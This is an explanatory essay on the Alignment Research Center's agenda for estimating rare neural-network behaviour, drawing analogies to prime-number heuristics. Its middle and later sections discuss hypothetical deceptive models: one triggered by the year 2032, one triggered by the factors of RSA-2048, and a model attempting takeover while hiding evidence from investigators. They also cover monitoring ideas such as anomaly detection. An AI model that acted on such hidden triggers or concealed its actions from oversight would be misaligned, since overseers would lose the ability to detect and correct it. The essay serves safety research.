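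Cramér's prediction for short intervals already allowed for chance deviations of this kind. Maier's exceptional intervals violate it because small errors from many primes added up in the same direction. An estimator for trained networks would have to handle both chance deviations and small errors that add up.

ARC's answer is to build up the advice during training, so that an explaining program can track the selection as it happens. If the training just searched for an unlucky setting, the program would record that too. The estimator couldn't check such a record, but ARC doesn't think it needs to, because a solution would guarantee accuracy on average over the randomness of training. This is a reasonable answer if someone can build the explaining program. The record on primes isn't evidence either way about whether that can be done, because primes have no training history.

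### A new object every time

All the corrections to the twin prime estimate follow from the definition of a prime. A trained network has no comparably short definition, but there is sometimes a short description of how it was produced. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network trained without records of human games. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce it.

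That description is short, although for a language model it would also have to include the training text. It is slow to use, because reproducing the network means repeating its training. The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before, though it admits that these thoughts are half-baked.

The primes are manageable because we know from the Chinese remainder theorem exactly how divisibility by different primes combines. We don't know of any such theorem for trained weights. The short definition of the primes doesn't explain why they are manageable, since the hash function SHA-256 also has a short definition and nobody has found any useful structure in its outputs.

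Number theorists have also had centuries to study one object, and what they learned about it never went out of date. General methods such as cumulant propagation carry over from one network to the next, but advice about a particular network's structure may not. Being able to run a network billions of times partly compensates for this, because it quickly exposes errors about the network's common behaviour, though not about behaviour too rare to appear in the runs.

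ARC hopes to make up the lost time by automating the search for explanations with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that mathematicians found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand, so a search powerful enough to find more complex behaviour might also be able to explain it. The argument is suggestive, but gradient descent trains a network by improving its score on a task, and nobody has yet written down a comparable score for explanations of trained networks.

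Human judgement is harder to replace. Number theorists knew not to apply Cramér's model to even numbers, and Christiano and colleagues object to random models partly because such decisions are informal. But an explanation of a neural network might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, in which case no expert could notice that it overlooked something like evenness. Comparing the explanation's estimates with samples of the network's common behaviour might not reveal the omission either. Cramér's model would have passed a test like that, because it is right about almost all intervals of the lengths that Maier studied.

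### What would catch a rare exception?

The exceptional intervals in the proof of Maier's theorem have a few percent too many or too few primes, and at most about 11 percent for lengths around (log x)², so the theorem doesn't show that a good heuristic can be wildly wrong about special cases.

A neural network can be deceptive. Hilton's example in *Low probability estimation* is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The bad behaviour might never appear in tests before then but could be common afterwards. Hilton's main reason to care about failures too rare to sample is that a change in the inputs can make them much more likely.

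Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to catch such a failure. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million and we run it on 10,000 samples. The typical sampling error is then about one in 100,000, ten times the probability we want to estimate. A program that always returned 0 would be more accurate than sampling, but its output would contain no information about the model. ARC therefore needs estimators that are much more accurate than sampling here. It expects to find them for networks with a lot of structure, but the principle itself doesn't guarantee that they exist.

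The principle also limits the error only on average over contexts, and ARC restricts it to questions that nobody has selected adversarially. If a model's outputs are 0 or 1 and evenly split in most contexts, matching the accuracy of 10,000 runs allows an average squared error of 0.000025. An estimate could be completely wrong, giving 0 instead of 1, in 25 of every million contexts and still meet that standard. Selberg's theorem similarly covers almost all short intervals but allows the exceptions in Maier's theorem.

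The record on primes suggests what an estimator would have to track. Maier's intervals are rare among all intervals but ordinary among those that start at a multiple of P, the product of the small primes. An estimator that used the starting point's remainders on division by those primes would predict the shortage or surplus. Leaving out the remainders hardly affects the average over all starting points, so checking the average would not reveal that they matter.

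For the model in Hilton's example, the corresponding fact is whether some internal signal for the year 2032 is on. If it is on for one input in a billion, its mean and variance are both about 10⁻⁹, and its covariance with any other on-or-off signal is no larger. An estimator that kept only the largest cumulants would discard this signal. To catch the failure, the estimator would have to keep signals that can switch the model's behaviour, however rarely they are on, and work out what the model does when they are on. It would also have to combine signals, since the switch might depend on several at once.

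Someone must then decide which inputs to ask about. In one scheme that ARC describes, a program searches for a distribution of inputs that makes the estimated chance of catastrophe as high as possible, while training adjusts the model to lower that chance. The search might well find inputs dated 2032.

This approach would struggle with a trigger that nobody can produce in advance. Christiano has used the example of a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Each factor is expected to have 1,024 binary digits. By the prime number theorem, there are about 10³⁰⁵ primes of that size, so a random guess would have about a 10⁻³⁰⁵ chance of being right. Even an exact estimate of this probability would provide almost no signal for training. ARC accepts that this case needs a more sophisticated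 method, and has not published one.

### The critique of ARC's agenda

A researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025 has published a long critique of its plans. The researcher mainly objects that ARC has no convincing way to find explanations or to direct them at the behaviour that matters.

At the time, ARC planned to define a score for explanations and use it to improve an explanation while the network trained. The critic doubts that anyone can define the right score. When a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama", the reason is a fact about American politics, which no analysis of the weights could derive. An explanation must therefore be allowed to assume some facts. But if it can assume any fact, it could assume that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. A model that behaves well only to pass its tests would then have the same explanation as an honest one.

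The critic also worries about wasted effort. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory that connects them. If the score rewards deep explanations, the search could end up rediscovering gravity, and it might run out of compute before it reached anything to do with deception.

The primes offer little guidance on either point, because every fact about them follows from a definition. Unlike the primes, a network trained on human text is not fully specified, because the inputs it will receive are left open even though its weights are fixed.

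An ARC researcher replied to the objections by saying that a framework for applying heuristic arguments convincingly to networks would probably be useful whether or not the larger plan succeeded. The same researcher later conceded that no realistic application to AI safety could avoid the problem of facts learned from data.

By 2026, ARC had a more definite answer, saying that it wants to explain everything in a purely computational system and take nothing for granted. Earlier it had been willing to accept the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. Now it wants to use the rules and the networks to calculate how much less often a model wins after losing its queen, and to get a more accurate result than playing out games would give.

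It has also dropped the plan to divide effort between questions. One explanation, roughly as long as the list of weights, would cover all the structure the network learned. The estimator would compute unstructured details itself, and capture more of them with more computing time. A very specific question might need some extra advice, about as long as the question.

Facts about the data would be learned separately, with a preference for simple ones, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The claim "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would expect to derive it from simpler facts. This answers the objection in principle, but ARC has not tested the answer and says this part of the problem is not its main focus at present.

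The Alignment Research Center adds that sampling is acceptable for learning about the data, because nature hasn't been optimised to fool us. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean that is in fact 0, so that 0.135 percent of them exceed 3. If we estimate that percentage by counting how many of 1,000 samples exceed 3, the typical error is 0.116 percentage points. If we instead use the samples only to estimate the mean, then calculate the percentage from the bell curve, the typical error is 0.014 percentage points. This gain depends on the inputs really following a bell curve. Real data may well contain a small separate cluster of large inputs, which would make the calculated percentage badly wrong.

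These replies clarify what ARC would have to explain, but not how to find the explanations. If anything, explaining all of a network's learned structure is more ambitious than the earlier goal.

The critic's other complaint is about how to focus the search on dangerous behaviour. ARC had considered attaching a slow but trustworthy catastrophe detector to the model and explaining why the detector rarely goes off. This would provide that focus, but the critic saw no plan for tracing the detector's outputs back through the model.

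In comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes how an estimator might be used without anyone reading the model's goals. We would ask for the chance that something would look horribly wrong if we investigated an incident. That estimate should jump when the model tries to take over, even though the estimator would never report the attempt itself. This fails if the model could hide the evidence from any investigation. We would then have to ask about the causes of what we observe, such as whether a diamond is really in a vault or only appears on the cameras. Christiano has ideas about how to do this but calls them far from a complete story.

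The Alignment Research Center (ARC) meant mechanistic anomaly detection, its name for checking whether an output looks good for the usual reasons, to help with such cases. In ARC's 2026 account, the author can't say how it would work, doubts that anyone else at ARC could, and reports that ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the tiny ones in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
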